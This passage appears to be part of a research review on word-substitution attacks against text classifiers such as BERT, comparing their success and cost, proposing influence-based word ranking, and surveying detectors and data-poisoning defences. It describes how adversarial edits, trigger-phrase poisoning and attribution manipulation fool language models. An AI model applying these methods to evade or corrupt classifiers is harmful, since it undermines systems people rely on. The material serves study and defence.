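GAversary, the most successful of the three attacks in Singh and colleagues' comparison, uses a genetic algorithm instead of ranking the words. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, favouring the better ones. Each candidate is a list of changes to the original text. For "green grapes are very tasty", one candidate replaces "grapes" with "apples" and "very" with "highly".

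The attack starts by making five random changes to each candidate. It prioritizes candidates that bring the victim's scores for the correct and incorrect labels closer together. It creates each new candidate from two existing ones, copying each of their changes with a probability of one half. If one has a useful replacement for "charming" and the other has one for "gentle", the new candidate may have both.

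GAversary then adds another change at a random position, excluding common function words. It uses up to four words on either side to find replacements that suit the context, and keeps the one that moves the victim's prediction furthest toward the wrong label. This continues until the label flips or the attack reaches its limit. The paper gives the size of the candidate collection as 60 in the text but 20 in a table.

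Choosing positions at random helps GAversary avoid committing early to a word that looks important but has no useful replacement. It also finds changes that work only in combination. However, the first candidates may already contain five changes, a quarter of the words in a typical Movie Reviews sentence. This probably helps explain why GAversary changed more words than the two attacks that rank words. GAversary also doesn't check part of speech or sentence similarity, so its search space is larger than theirs.

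GAversary needs the victim's scores but not its parameters, gradients or training data. Its success in this comparison doesn't show that random positions are better than ranked ones, because the attacks also differ in their replacements, constraints and number of queries. A fair test of an influence ranking would keep those the same and change only the order in which the attack tries the words.

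## How the attacks compare in success, cost and preserved meaning

Published success rates for attacks on text classifiers range from less than 1% to 100%. Much of this range comes from differences in the tests' victim models, text lengths, allowed changes and numbers of queries. Comparing the attacks therefore first requires separating figures that measure different things.

### Two kinds of measurement

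In an evasion experiment, the classifier stays fixed. Researchers alter texts that it labelled correctly and count how many labels change. They don't alter the texts it mislabelled, so its accuracy cannot rise.

A training-set experiment trains one classifier on the original data and another on the altered data, then tests both on the same unaltered texts. Retraining can correct old mistakes as well as cause new ones. If it causes 50 new mistakes and corrects 20 old ones in a test set of 1,000 reviews, accuracy falls by 3 points, although 70 predictions have changed. Some of these changes would also happen after retraining on identical data.

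Converting the accuracy figures in *Pair the Dots* into success rates and comparing them with TextFooler's would therefore be misleading. The attacks also have different requirements for meaning. An evasion attack has to preserve the meaning of the text that the classifier gets wrong, while a clean-label training-set attack has to keep the training texts consistent with their labels.

| Attack | What it changes, and when | Access needed | Main computation | Queries per text | Measured outcome |
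|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym edits in *Pair the Dots* | Training texts, before training | Parameters, training data and test texts | Influence scores, then retraining | None | Retrained model's accuracy on IMDb falls from 93.2% to 68.1% with one edit per test review |
| Input edits guided by influence | Input, after training | Training data and parameters of the victim or a substitute | A gradient for every training text | Only to test replacements | None |
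| HotFlip, word version | Input, after training | Parameters | One forward and one backward pass per change | None beyond the attacker's own copy | 2% success on film reviews |
| TextFooler | Input, after training | Scores | Testing deletions, then replacements | About 166 | 64% success against BERT on Movie Reviews |
| GAversary | Input, after training | Scores | Combining and altering candidate texts | About 133 | 77% success against BERT on Movie Reviews |
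| PivotAttack | Input, after training | Labels | Masking random words to find a group that holds the label | At most 100 | 50.6% success against an LSTM on Movie Reviews |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks because they come from different experimental setups. For example, HotFlip could change at most two words under strict constraints, and TextFooler's success rate and query count come from separate experiments.

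### Five attacks on Bangla classifiers

*destroR* comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. The researchers trained five language models on each of four data sets to classify the sentiment of Bangla texts, mostly from social media. They tested TextFooler, BAE and three attacks of their own. One paraphrases the text, another translates it into English and back, and the third replaces a single word with a suggestion from a masked language model.

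Before these tests, every classifier went through adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. The training took three forms, using paraphrases, back-translations, or texts from all the attack families. The table shows the success rates, averaged over the models and data sets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all | Mean |
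|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The abstract gives BAE's 54.2% success rate without mentioning that the classifiers had already had this training. The matching tests on undefended classifiers were unfinished, so the table can't show how much the training helped. BAE was the most successful attack on all five models, with success rates from 40.2% to 64.2%. The experiment used only one random seed.

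Each altered text had to score at least 0.7 for similarity to the original under LaBSE, a multilingual sentence-embedding model. Such a threshold may favour word substitution, because changing one word in a long comment can keep the similarity high even if the new word reverses the meaning. A faithful paraphrase changes much more of the wording and may score lower. The paper says that all five attacks followed an identical protocol, but it is unclear whether TextFooler and BAE had to meet this threshold.

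The paper also limits its word-swap attack to changing 20% of the tokens. Because the attack replaces only one word, this limit matters only for very short texts, such as a four-word text, where one replacement changes 25%. For longer texts, the main restriction is the single replacement, whereas TextFooler and BAE can change several words. In an earlier test on one undefended classifier, the word swap succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts and was the strongest of the three new attacks. The paper attributes the word swap's later failure partly to adversarial training, but the failure is surprisingly complete even against models trained only on paraphrases.

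The paraphrase and back-translation attacks also generate only one new version of each text, while TextFooler and BAE test many replacements. If every paraphrase had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on about 80% of texts. Paraphrases of the same text resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still change the order in the table. The results therefore don't establish that substitution is inherently stronger than paraphrase.

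### English reviews and larger language models

The order of BAE and TextFooler reverses in an English test in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), which used a BERT classifier trained on Movie Reviews. TextFooler lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 16.0%, BAE to 31.3%, a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues to 43.0%, and a typo attack by Pruthi and colleagues to 51.8%. These accuracies imply success rates of about 82%, 66%, 53% and 43%, respectively.

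The paper's other figures don't quite match. It lists 4,200 adversarial sentences from TextFooler for 4,350 correct predictions, or 97%, and about 3,000 from each of the other attacks, or 69%. TextFooler has the highest success rate either way. It relies on embeddings that place English synonyms close together, and comparable resources for Bangla are scarce, which may explain why it did worse on Bangla text.

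Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, attacked three language models used as classifiers without training for the tasks. They trained a smaller model, a Polish version of RoBERTa, as a substitute and used SHAP to find the words that mattered most to it. They then altered up to ten of these words in each text and gave the altered texts to the larger models. The attack used no feedback from the larger models.

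The table gives results for two of their tasks, averaged over the number of words changed. The typing errors imitate hitting a neighbouring key, and the related words are synonyms and similar terms from a Polish dictionary database.

| Model and task | Accuracy before attack | Success with typing errors | Success with related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-7B, cyberbullying | 65% | 45.2% | 17.3% |
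| Mistral-7B, cyberbullying | 82% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cyberbullying | 87% | 14.8% | 6.2% |
| Bielik-7B, hotel and medical reviews | 40% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B, hotel and medical reviews | 68% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hotel and medical reviews | 69% | 5.1% | 1.3% |

Typing errors worked better than related words in every row, but success rates depended at least as much on the model and the task as on the type of attack. The models were also weak classifiers. In the cyberbullying test, a failed substitute model that gave every tweet the same label still scored 87%. Some of the flips may therefore reflect answers that were already unstable. The models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are well behind current ones. Results in English could also differ.

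Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which words to change, using the substitute models as victims. SHAP gave the highest success rates. On shop reviews, it averaged 25% against the RoBERTa model, compared with 10% for the plain gradient. Overall, the plain gradient did about as well as picking words at random. The ranking can matter a lot when an attack changes a fixed number of words without checking the result. Most attacks do check, so they may recover from a poor ranking.

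### Does the order of the words matter?

*Searching for a Search Method* compared search methods for attacking BERT and LSTM classifiers, keeping the candidate replacements and constraints the same. Four searches ranked the words by importance, and a fifth took them in random order.

The table shows the results for BERT on short film reviews and longer Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The candidate replacements came from word embeddings, WordNet, or HowNet, which groups words by shared units of meaning. PWWS ranks each word partly by how much its best replacement changes the score. Greedy search tests all the replacements again before every change instead of following a fixed order.

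| Texts and candidates | Random order | Gradient | Deletion | PWWS | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, embeddings | 17.6% (12) | 19.8% (14) | 17.0% (29) | 21.0% (41) | 20.6% (35) |
| Movie Reviews, WordNet | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) | 54.0% (40) | 58.2% (71) | 59.4% (69) |
| Movie Reviews, HowNet | 48.8% (49) | 56.6% (46) | 53.6% (59) | 73.6% (205) | 78.6% (214) |
| Yelp, embeddings | 29.9% (61) | 33.2% (55) | 33.7% (189) | 35.3% (259) | 39.5% (810) |
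| Yelp, WordNet | 53.9% (118) | 53.7% (94) | 54.3% (238) | 58.2% (395) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 72.3% (279) | 77.6% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 95.1% (1,300) | 93.2% (3,668) |

Across the study's 15 combinations of model, texts and candidates, ranking by deletion beat random order by an average of 3.7 percentage points, with a median of 1.7. Most of the benefit came with HowNet candidates, where the average gain was 9.1 points, compared with 1.4 for embeddings and 0.5 for WordNet. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the film-review tests used 500 texts and a difference of 0.6 points is only three reviews.

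Every version eventually tries every word, but the order still affects success, probably because of the similarity constraint, which compares the altered text with the original. Each replacement uses up some of the allowed difference, so an attack that replaces unimportant words first may have too little left when it reaches a word that could flip the label.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Don't Search for a Search Method* by running the same film-review attack with and without the constraints. With the constraints, deletion succeeded on 17.0% of reviews and random order on 16.8%. Without them, both succeeded on more than 99%, and the ranking affected only the number of queries (148 for deletion, 173 for random order) and the share of words changed (16% and 20%).

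Berger and colleagues also explain why the constrained attacks differ so little. Under the required similarity, words in the embedding table have an average of 0.72 permitted neighbours, and those with at least one have an average of 2.63, so an attack can easily try them all. A single pass through the words in random order, replacing each with a random neighbour, still succeeded on 11.5% of film reviews with about five queries. They conclude that such benchmarks are too restricted to show whether one search method is better than another.

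Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, take the opposite position. They accept that attacks succeed by changing important words first, so they train classifiers to depend more evenly on all the words in a text. Their "influence" is the length of a word's gradient and has nothing to do with training examples. They remove some of the most or least important words from a sentence and teach the model to represent the shortened versions like the original.

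Removing important words during training, without using any adversarial examples, raised average accuracy under attack from 6.9% to 17.5%. For BERT on Movie Reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 8.3% to 30.7%, but removing random words instead still raised it to 22.3%. More than half of the improvement did not depend on knowing which words were important. The rest is indirect evidence that a model's reliance on a few words helps attacks succeed.

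For an influence-based ranking, the gap between deletion and PWWS matters more than the gap between deletion and random order. On film reviews with HowNet candidates, deletion gained about 5 points over random order, and PWWS gained another 20 by taking the replacements into account. An influence score for the original word ignores its replacements, so it would miss most of that improvement even if it matched deletion without using any queries.

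### What an influence ranking would cost

The unit of computation here is one run of the classifier on one text, so ranking the words of a 20-word review by deletion takes 20 units. A gradient takes about three units, because it needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward one.

For TracIn-WE, the 9,000 training gradients for Movie Reviews cost 27,000 units. Each review to attack then needs only one new gradient, which saves 17 units compared with deletion, so the initial work pays off after

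$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 3}{20 - 3} \approx 1{,}588 \text{ reviews}$$

The test set has only 1,000 reviews. With five checkpoints, the initial computation rises to 135,000 units and the computation per review to 15 units, so the attacker would have to attack 27,000 reviews to break even.

| Ranking | Initial cost | Cost per review | Total for 1,000 reviews | Victim queries for ranking, per review |
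|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency on a substitute | 0 | 3 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Deletion on the victim | 0 | 20 | 20,000 | 20 |
| TracIn-WE on a substitute, one checkpoint | 27,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 0 |
| TracIn-WE on a substitute, five checkpoints | 135,000 | 15 | 150,000 | 0 |

These totals exclude training the substitute and the comparisons between stored gradients, which take little compute. Influence compares better with deletion on longer texts, because deletion needs one run per word. With 25,000 training reviews of 200 words each, TracIn-WE with one checkpoint would break even after about 380 attacked reviews, since deletion would need 200 runs per review.

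Storage is manageable if the attacker keeps only the word-embedding gradients. A 20-word review produces 20 lists of 768 numbers, or about 61 kilobytes, and the whole training set takes about 0.55 gigabytes. Storing the gradients for all 110 million parameters of BERT would take about 4 terabytes for the same set.

Influence functions take more computation because they use the inverse Hessian. Han and colleagues reported ten minutes per test sentence for BERT. At that rate, ranking training examples for 1,000 reviews would take about a week, not counting the time to divide the influence among words.

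An influence ranking from a substitute saves 20 victim queries per review, but saliency on the same substitute saves as many with a tenth of the computation in the 1,000-review example. *Explain2Attack* (2020) also learns word-importance scores without querying the victim. An influence ranking would have to be better than both alternatives to justify its computation.

### What readers notice

Most of these success rates don't measure whether an altered text kept its meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) checks this for 170 IMDb reviews and a RoBERTa classifier. The researchers ran four automated attacks and recruited 43 people to fool the classifier by replacing words, with live feedback on its predictions. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

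| Attack | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Words changed | Queries | Texts with more grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 11 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

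The averages for words changed and queries cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of valid successes, about 92% for TextFooler, 35% for BAE and 28% for the human participants. The human participants needed very few queries, but that count excludes the queries used to highlight important words for them, about one per word.

Keeping the sentiment is a lenient standard for long reviews. In one example, TextFooler changes "dullest" to "neatest" in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", which nearly reverses the sentence's meaning. Raters still considered the review very negative, presumably because of the rest of the text. In a one-sentence review, the same replacement would probably have changed the sentiment.

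The raters also found texts less natural when the attacks had changed more words (correlation −0.31). In the unconstrained test by Berger and colleagues, ranking words by deletion hardly raised the success rate over random order, but it changed fewer words, so it may produce more natural text.

Readers may judge altered text differently when they can't compare it with the original. In *Graded Suspiciousness*, Tonni and colleagues showed people single sentences from film reviews and asked whether a computer had altered them. The scale ran from 1 (very confident it had not) to 5 (very confident it had).

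| Sentences | Mean suspicion score | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| Alzantot's genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi's typo attack | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

TextFooler and the genetic attack scored differently from the originals, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Raters found the sentences from BAE and the typo attack clearly more suspicious. Individual judgements varied so much that three raters agreed fully on only 43 of 315 sentences. The scores also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told a new group that most sentences had been altered, even the originals scored 2.42, although the order of the attacks stayed the same.

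Other surveys found TextFooler easier to spot. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which judges identified 69.2% of its sentences as altered, where guessing would give 50%. They also cite a 2023 survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which people suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts but only 50.6% of BAE's. Tonni and colleagues found the reverse order and could not explain the difference. Claims that one attack is less noticeable than another therefore need support from more than one survey.

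TextFooler does worse when readers compare its texts with the originals, so a text can evidently look human-written without being faithful to the original. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, asked people to rate pairs of original and altered texts from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Only 17% of the film-review pairs got a 1, while 34% got a 4 or 5. For Trustpilot customer reviews, the shares were 10% and 25%.

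The Trustpilot ratings also show that readers particularly dislike changes to names. Pairs in which TextFooler had altered a name averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 overall. In one pair, it changed "the us and china" to "the us and porcelain". Wrong word endings were much more common but made no significant difference to the ratings. All the error types together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. An attack can easily leave names unchanged, which would improve its texts whatever ranking it used.

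### A fair test of influence ranking

None of these comparisons includes a ranking based on training data. A suitable experiment would add one to the design of *Searching for a Search Method* and keep everything else the same. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* also recommends comparing search methods on identical sets of permitted texts.

The victim could be a BERT classifier trained on Movie Reviews, with its parameters fixed before the attack. For every word in every test review, the researchers would prepare one list of replacements and use it for all the attacks. They would also use the same limits on similarity, part of speech and number of changed words, and exclude names. Each attack would go through the words in its assigned order, keep the best replacement for each, and stop when the label flips or the queries run out. Only the order would vary:

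- **Influence:** the word's total TracIn-WE contribution over the training set, with one version that keeps the signs and another that ignores them.
- **Saliency:** the length of the gradient for the word's embedding.
- **Deletion:** the fall in the probability of the correct label when the word is missing.
- **Random:** the average over at least ten shuffled orders.

A ranking from word counts would be a useful addition because it uses the training data without gradients. If it did as well as influence, the gradients would add nothing. PWWS would give an idea of how much a ranking could gain by taking the replacements into account.

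With the strict embedding constraint on candidates, even a perfect ranking might look no better than a random one. HowNet candidates leave more room for a difference between the two rankings, but human raters would have to check that they preserve the meaning.

Every query should count toward the limit, including those used for ranking. Researchers should report success at several limits, such as 10, 25, 50 and 100. *BufferSearch* (2023) found several times as many adversarial texts as TextFooler and PWWS under tight limits, but the difference shrank as the limits rose. Researchers should also average the number of queries over all attacks, including failures, because otherwise an attack that gives up on difficult texts appears to need few queries.

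The experiment needs two versions because the rankings require different access to the victim. In the first, the attacker computes influence and saliency on the victim. In the second, the attacker computes all the rankings, including deletion, on a substitute and uses the victim only to test replacements. The substitute could be trained on the victim's training data with a different random seed, or on separate data of the same kind. Comparing these two substitutes would show how much the ranking depends on having the victim's data.

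The Movie Reviews test set is barely large enough. BERT labels about 850 of its 1,000 sentences correctly. Suppose influence and saliency lead to different outcomes for 10% of these, or 85 sentences. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is then about

$$\frac{\sqrt{85}}{850} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The experiment would often miss a true difference of 2 points but would usually detect one of 4 points. Repeating it with several victim models and data sets would help detect smaller differences and would show whether the result depends on one training run.

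Finally, raters who don't know which ranking produced a text should judge its label and compare its meaning with the original's. The main outcome would be the share of originally correct predictions that the attack flips without changing the text's label or meaning, as judged by the raters. An attacker has no reason to compute influence if it beats random order but only matches saliency on the same substitute model. If influence finds more valid adversarial examples than saliency within the same number of queries, the training data has supplied information that the gradient alone did not.

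## Using influence estimates to detect attacks

If adversarial texts depend on different training examples from ordinary texts, influence estimates contain some information about a classifier's weaknesses. Researchers have tested this by building detectors that use influence to tell adversarial texts from ordinary ones. Detecting an adversarial text is easier than generating one, because the attacker has already found the change that fools the classifier.

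### Influential examples and nearest neighbours

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, estimated which training images most helped the network's prediction for each image. They also found each image's nearest neighbours, the training images that the network represents most similarly just before its final layer. For ordinary images, the most helpful training images tended to be close neighbours, but for adversarial images they were often much farther away.

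The same could happen with text. Suppose replacing "charming" with "winsome" makes a classifier label a favourable review negative. The altered review's nearest neighbours might still be favourable reviews of similar films, while a few unrelated negative reviews containing "winsome" contribute most to the negative label.

The detector, called Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions (NNIF), has three steps:

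1. Estimate the influence of the training images on the prediction, and select the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful.
2. Sort the training images by their distance from the input, and record the rank and distance of each selected image.
3. Pass these numbers to a logistic regression that has learned to separate ordinary from adversarial images.

Cohen and colleagues tested six attacks on three data sets and compared NNIF with three other detectors. They measured the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. NNIF had the best or joint best result in 15 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set. Its AUC was at least 95% on two data sets, but only 75% and 77% for two attacks on the third. In one test, the distances to the helpful images worked almost as well alone (99.79%) as all the measurements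 together (99.82%).

They also designed an attack to evade NNIF, but it lowered the detector's accuracy only from 92.0% to 90.8%. The attack kept the altered image close to the training images that had helped the original prediction, whereas NNIF measures the distance to those that help the new one. An attack that targeted those distances might do better.

### The test on text

*What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023) adapted NNIF to two BERT classifiers. One labelled IMDb film reviews, which average 262 words. The other predicted whether one sentence in a MultiNLI (MNLI) pair follows from the other. Their original accuracies were 92.9% and 82.0%, respectively.

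They attacked both classifiers with Pruthi's typo attack, which could alter up to half of the words, and a faster version of Alzantot's genetic attack, which replaces words with synonyms. For each combination, they used up to 5,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and the same number of successful adversarial versions. They trained the detectors on 80% of these texts and tested them on the rest.

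To limit the computation, they estimated influence for a random sample of 6,000 training examples. They set $M$ to 500, so the logistic regression received 2,000 ranks and distances per text. The table compares NNIF's accuracy with that of seven other detectors, on a task where guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | What it examines | IMDb, typos | IMDb, synonyms | MultiNLI, typos | MultiNLI, synonyms |
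|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNIF | Influence and neighbours | 100% | 89.9% | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the centre of each class | 91.7% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| DISP | Words that look altered | 89.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 61.4% |
| RSV | Votes after random synonym swaps | – | 88.8% | – | 60.5% |
| SHAP | Contributions to the prediction | 81.2% | 76.4% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| MDRE | Neighbour distances in four models | 84.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 62.3% |
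| LID | How neighbour distances spread out | 81.4% | 67.5% | 70.4% | 58.4% |
| FGWS | Rare words | – | 75.5% | – | 61.1% |

NNIF came first in three of the four tests and a close second in the other to DISP, which had the advantage of more training data. NNIF's lead over RSV on IMDb synonyms is about 23 texts out of 2,000, which could be chance. The perfect score on IMDb typos is less impressive than it looks, because simpler tools such as spellcheckers can also spot a review with many misspelled words.

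On MultiNLI, NNIF misjudged about a quarter of the texts. In one published example, a synonym attack changed "figure of speech" to "digit of speech" in both sentences, and BERT's answer changed from "follows" to "contradicts". The three training examples that most supported the new answer ranked 2,185th, 4,956th and 5,473rd among the altered text's neighbours, which is the kind of mismatch NNIF is meant to detect.

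Accuracy generally rose with $M$, levelling off on IMDb but apparently still rising on MultiNLI at $M = 500$. On images, values as low as 30 had worked better. The useful signal in text therefore seems to be spread over hundreds of training examples, so an attacker may struggle to learn a text's weak point by reading only the top few.

### What influence contributed

Tonni and Dras also tested influence and nearest neighbours separately. Using 1,000 texts and their adversarially altered versions, they found the 100 most influential training examples for each original and each altered text, and plotted them in a two-dimensional projection of the model's representations. They measured how well a classifier could separate the original text's examples from the altered text's, and repeated the test with nearest neighbours.

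| Texts and attack | Influential examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, typos | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| IMDb, synonyms | 78.1% | 56.4% |
| MultiNLI, typos | 64.0% | 56.3% |
| MultiNLI, synonyms | 56.0% | 56.3% |

In three of the four tests, the attack changed which training examples were influential much more than it changed the nearest neighbours. For MultiNLI synonyms, neither set alone separated attacked inputs from clean ones well, but NNIF reached 73.5% by combining the two.

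Part of this separation may be due to the new label alone. Training reviews that support a positive prediction are mostly positive, so two ordinary reviews with opposite labels would probably also have different influential examples. The experiment did not include such pairs.

NNIF examines one text at a time, so this problem does not directly affect its accuracy. But both studies left out ordinary inputs that the classifier had mislabelled. The most helpful training examples for these inputs may also lie far from the inputs' nearest neighbours, in which case NNIF would partly be detecting mistakes in general. BERT mislabels 7% of the IMDb test reviews without any attack, and a detector in real use would have to deal with such reviews.

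NNIF also requires a lot of computation, because it needs new influence estimates for every incoming text. FastIF is faster because it estimates influence only for a text's nearest neighbours. NNIF can't use FastIF, because the influential examples would then always be neighbours.

### Why ordinary estimates miss planted examples

Influence estimates can help detect training-set attacks. If a few planted examples cause a model to mislabel a text, they should be among the most influential training examples for that text. However, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that standard estimates often fail to rank planted examples highly.

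In one experiment, networks were trained on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". The networks labelled every new zero an aeroplane, so the planted zeros clearly affected their predictions. Yet influence functions often ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential training examples for a new zero.

The cause is the size of the gradients. The planted zeros resemble each other, so the network quickly learns to label them very confidently, and their losses and gradients become tiny. Suppose the network gives a planted zero's label a probability of 0.999 and a photograph's label a probability of 0.9. The factor of $1-p$ in their gradients is 0.001 for the zero and 0.1 for the photograph. Suppose also that the zero's gradient points in the same direction as the test image's (a cosine similarity of 1), while the photograph's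 is almost unrelated to it (0.05). The photograph still scores higher, with 0.005 against 0.001.

Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divide each gradient by its length, which they call renormalisation. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). Leaving out a constant for the batch size, the formula is

$$\text{GAS}(z,z') = \sum_{i} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z';\theta_{t_i})\rVert}$$

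The table shows how well each method ranked the planted zeros above the photographs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.015.

| Method | Standard | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| TracIn | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracInCP | 0.309 | 0.977 |

Renormalisation also discards real information. It would give the four "best" reviews scores of equal size, although deleting the negative one changes the model far more than deleting a positive one. Its advantage is in finding groups of examples that together determine a prediction. In experiments on ordinary image data, deleting the groups ranked highest by renormalised scores caused at least as many errors on the test image as deleting those ranked highest by standard scores.

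### Finding the target of an attack

A defender usually doesn't know which text an attacker wants the model to mislabel. FIT, the framework that Hammoudeh and Lowd built on GAS, searches for that text among those the defender is worried about. The influence scores of the training examples roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary text, but for a target, the small group of planted examples scores far above the rest.

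FIT subtracts the median from each score, divides by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, and takes the $\kappa$-th highest result. With $\kappa = 10$, one odd training example can't trigger an alarm, but a group of 50 can. Once FIT has found a likely target, it removes the training examples with extreme scores and retrains the model, repeating these steps until the target's label changes.

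The text experiment used a poisoning attack by Wallace and colleagues that plants altered sentences in the training data to make a model mislabel texts containing a chosen phrase. The attacker added 50 sentences to the 67,349 in a film-review data set used to train RoBERTa, and the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time. FIT identified the targets almost perfectly. The cleaning step removed 99.6% of the planted sentences and 0.02% (about 13) of the others. Accuracy on ordinary texts rose by 0.2 points. The attack's success rate on the identified targets fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the cleaning continues until the label changes.

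Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that FIT may fail if the attacker plants fewer than $\kappa$ examples, controls a large share of the data (such as 10%), or makes examples that work without being unusually influential. The synonym attack in *Pair the Dots* could be hard for FIT to detect because it edited a large share of the IMDb training data.

They tested the third possibility on images by designing poison that also kept its GAS scores low. The quality of GAS's ranking of the planted images fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They did not try this with text, where an attacker has less freedom because each change must replace a whole token.

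### Manipulating the scores

A defender who relies on influence estimates must also consider that someone may tamper with them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) study a setting where, for each validation example, a developer pays the suppliers of the 100 most influential training examples, and a dishonest supplier wants a larger share of the payments.

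The Outlier Attack uses ordinary evasion attacks to raise the influence scores of a supplier's training examples. The supplier alters examples so that the developer's current model misclassifies them or becomes less confident, keeps the correct labels, and submits them for the next round of training. The altered examples have high losses and large gradients, which tend to raise their influence scores.

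On images, the supplier provided 1% to 2.5% of the training data, and the attack multiplied its share of the payments by 1.9 to 6.4. Random noise of the same size left the share almost unchanged in two settings and raised it by about a third in another. The Shadow Attack, a different method, trains imitation models on similar data and adjusts the images to raise the images' scores on those models. It multiplied the share by 2.1 to 4.6.

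The only text experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The supplier altered 20 of the 6,274 training examples with TextFooler, and their share of the payments rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. The experiment did not compare TextFooler with random word changes, and it covered only one attribution method, TRAK. Renormalisation might weaken the attack, because it removes the advantage of large gradients, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

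In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024), the dishonest party trains the model but does not change the data. It looks for parameters that keep accuracy nearly the same but put a chosen training example at the top of the influence ranking. This worked for 64% to 88% of the chosen images on three data sets when accuracy could fall by at most 3 points, and for 85% to 94% when accuracy could fall by any amount. All these models were logistic regressions on fixed image features. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some data sets contain an example that no logistic regression can put at the top.

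Changing the scores in general is even easier, because multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression by a positive constant leaves every predicted label the same. In the four-review model, doubling $\theta$ raises the probability of "positive" from 0.75 to 0.90, and the negative review's gradient goes from three times to nine times as large as a positive review's. On tables of personal data, this scaling distorted the results of a procedure that uses influence to make models fairer, and a measure of unequal treatment between groups rose by up to 16 percentage points.

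Among other defences, Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss. In the four-review model, this check would expose the doubling, because the gradients now add up to 0.6 instead of zero. A deep network is harder to check because ordinary training often stops before it reaches a minimum.

Neither study tried to mislead a detector like NNIF or FIT. Their methods require control of the training data or the training process, so an evasion attacker who controls only the input could not use them against NNIF.

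### Newer detectors for text

Two methods from 2026 detect adversarial texts without using influence. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) ranks a text's words by gradient, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how much the model's representation of the text changes. Masking changed the representation about 1.9 times as much in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones. A small network then uses the pattern of changes to classify the text as adversarial or ordinary.

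They tested GPS on three data sets, two victim models, and the attacks TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. Its accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations. The abstract gives over 85%, but five combinations, all with BERT-Attack, fell below that, and the lowest was 75.5%. Masking random words instead of those with the highest gradients gave an average of 77.5%, so ranking words by gradient added 11 points without any information from the victim's training data.

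GPS needs the victim's gradients and a supply of adversarial examples to train on. It often, but not always, detected attacks it had not trained on. When Tuck and Verma trained it on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack's word replacements, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

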